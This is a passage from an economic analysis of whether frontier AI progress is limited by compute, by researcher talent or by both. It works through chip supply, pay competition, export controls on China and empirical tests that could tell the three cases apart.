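The supply of chips is also nearly fixed in the time it takes to build the next model. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year and building a data centre takes one to two years. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and a new factory takes four to five.

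Until then, bidding for chips can be as zero-sum as bidding for researchers. If factories can make two million advanced chips this year and developer A buys 200,000 more than it planned, everyone else gets 200,000 fewer. If all developers double their budgets, the price doubles and each gets the same number as before. Romer's equation for spending on scientists also applies to chips while their supply is fixed.

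The four big technology companies plan to spend about 80% more than in 2025. If that buys 40% more chips, buildings and power, the average price will have risen by about 29%. The spending figures don't show how much of the increase is due to higher prices.

China is also short of AI chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips around the world because it can't make enough for customers at home. Chinese developers therefore have to compete for the chips it does make.

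Over five years or more, high chip prices give chipmakers both the money and a reason to build factories, while high pay does less to increase the number of experienced researchers.

Competition for chips also affects competition for researchers. Top researchers told Axios that they care deeply about access to computing power and influence over what their employer builds. A developer that outbids its rivals for chips therefore has an advantage in recruiting, and may hire a researcher for less than a richer rival with fewer chips would have to pay.

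### When each input makes the other more valuable

In the mixed case, compute and researchers both limit progress, and more of one makes the other more valuable. The superstar in Epoch AI's example gains an insight from three large experiments in ten, while an ordinary good researcher gains one from two in ten. If each insight is worth $100 million and each experiment costs $25 million, an experiment run by the ordinary researcher is worth $20 million on average, so buying compute for another one loses money. An experiment run by the superstar is worth $30 million on average, so the developer should buy more compute.

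The superstar is also worth more once the developer can run more experiments. If it goes from ten experiments a year to fifty, the extra insights she brings are worth $500 million a year instead of $100 million. A rival that wants to keep up has to bid more for both researchers and chips. The two races can therefore speed each other up, until the developers run out of experiments worth doing.

A mix of compute and researchers' judgement explains what developers do better than either alone. Meta wouldn't have offered nine-figure pay packages in 2025 if any competent researcher would do. Researchers also care a lot about chips, which they wouldn't if judgement were enough. But developers can misjudge what they need, and Meta also needs chips to serve its customers.

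### Which consequences survive in the mixed case

Researchers would still be paid very highly, and their pay may rise further. Under the intermediate formula from the previous section, with equal weights, research output is the square root of the product of compute and labour. If compute quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, one more researcher adds twice as much output as before. Pay could then double without any researcher becoming more able.

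Know-how still spreads when people change jobs, but mostly among developers that have plenty of chips. By the same formula, a recruit adds only a fifth as much at a developer with a twenty-fifth of the compute per researcher. Poaching could keep the leading developers close together while smaller companies fall further behind.

Spies would want both kinds of secret, but export controls would make some of what they obtain less useful. A Chinese developer that is short of chips gains less from an American researcher's advice about large experiments. That advice becomes more useful if the United States lets the developer buy more H200s, so a government that loosens chip controls may also need to protect its researchers better.

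Visa and travel rules still matter, but their effect depends on chip policy. If three million H200s reached China, its developers could offer returning researchers much better facilities, and some who now prefer California might go home. Chinese exit controls keep talented people in a country with too few chips for them to use their skills fully. The United States wastes some of its advantage when it turns away people who could have used its data centres well.

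Researchers keep some power over safety, but less than in the talent-limited case. In the earlier example, a ten-month project took a month longer if ten of the developer's 100 key researchers quit and the company could not replace them. Under the square-root formula, 18 would have to quit to cause the same delay. The company could offset that loss with 22% more compute, but a large chip order might take half a year to arrive. A government could also cause a month's delay by withholding 18% of the compute, so in the mixed case a developer may have to satisfy both its staff and its government.

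### How to tell the three cases apart

The questions that Cunningham and colleagues would put to managers should get different answers in the three cases:

| | Output with twice the researchers | Output with twice the compute | Output with twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent-limited | 2 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| Compute-limited | unchanged | 2 times | 2 times |
| Mixed (square-root formula) | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |

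The question about researchers should ask about doubling the number of hard-to-replace researchers, since doubling the number of beginners could leave output unchanged even in the talent-limited case. Managers may also exaggerate the value of whatever they want in the next budget, so it would be better to study unplanned disruptions. If a power company connects a data centre six months late, the developer's next model should be late in the compute-limited case and close to on time in the talent-limited one. If twenty leading researchers leave, the opposite should happen. In the mixed case, both events should cause a moderate delay.

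Records of chip use and researcher pay would also help. A developer is short of talent if its expensive chips sit idle for lack of good experiments, and short of compute if good proposals wait months for chips. In the mixed case, a developer should raise its offers to researchers after it gets a large new cluster, because each researcher is then worth more to it. But a company that has just raised money may buy more chips and raise pay at the same time, so an unexpected delay to a cluster would be a cleaner test than its planned opening.

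The November rule on remote access may provide the largest test of whether compute decides the race, because if it works, many Chinese developers will lose compute but keep their researchers. Those developers have stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips made at home. That may reflect their researchers' talent, but they have also been able to rent American chips, buy smuggled ones and train on the outputs of American models.

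Whitfill and colleagues give a formula for what should happen next. In simplified form, capability grows in proportion to

C + r × [(1 − α) × C + α × L]

where C is the growth rate of compute, L is the growth rate of research labour, α is the weight on labour in finding better algorithms, and r is how strongly research effort improves algorithms. The first C is there because larger training runs raise capability even with the same algorithms.

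If r is 1 and compute and labour have been growing at the same rate, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of capability by half when α is 0 (the compute-limited case), by three-eighths when α is 0.5, and by a quarter when α is 1 (only people improve algorithms). Suppose the length of task that Chinese models can complete had been doubling every four months, or growing 16-fold in 16 months. Over the same period, it would now grow about 4-fold when α is 0, 5.7-fold when α is 0.5, and 8-fold when α is 1.

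METR's tests could probably distinguish 4-fold from 8-fold growth, but might not distinguish either from 5.7-fold. An observer would also need to know how much compute Chinese developers had lost after accounting for smuggling. If smugglers replaced half of the lost compute, a compute-limited race could look like a talent-limited one.
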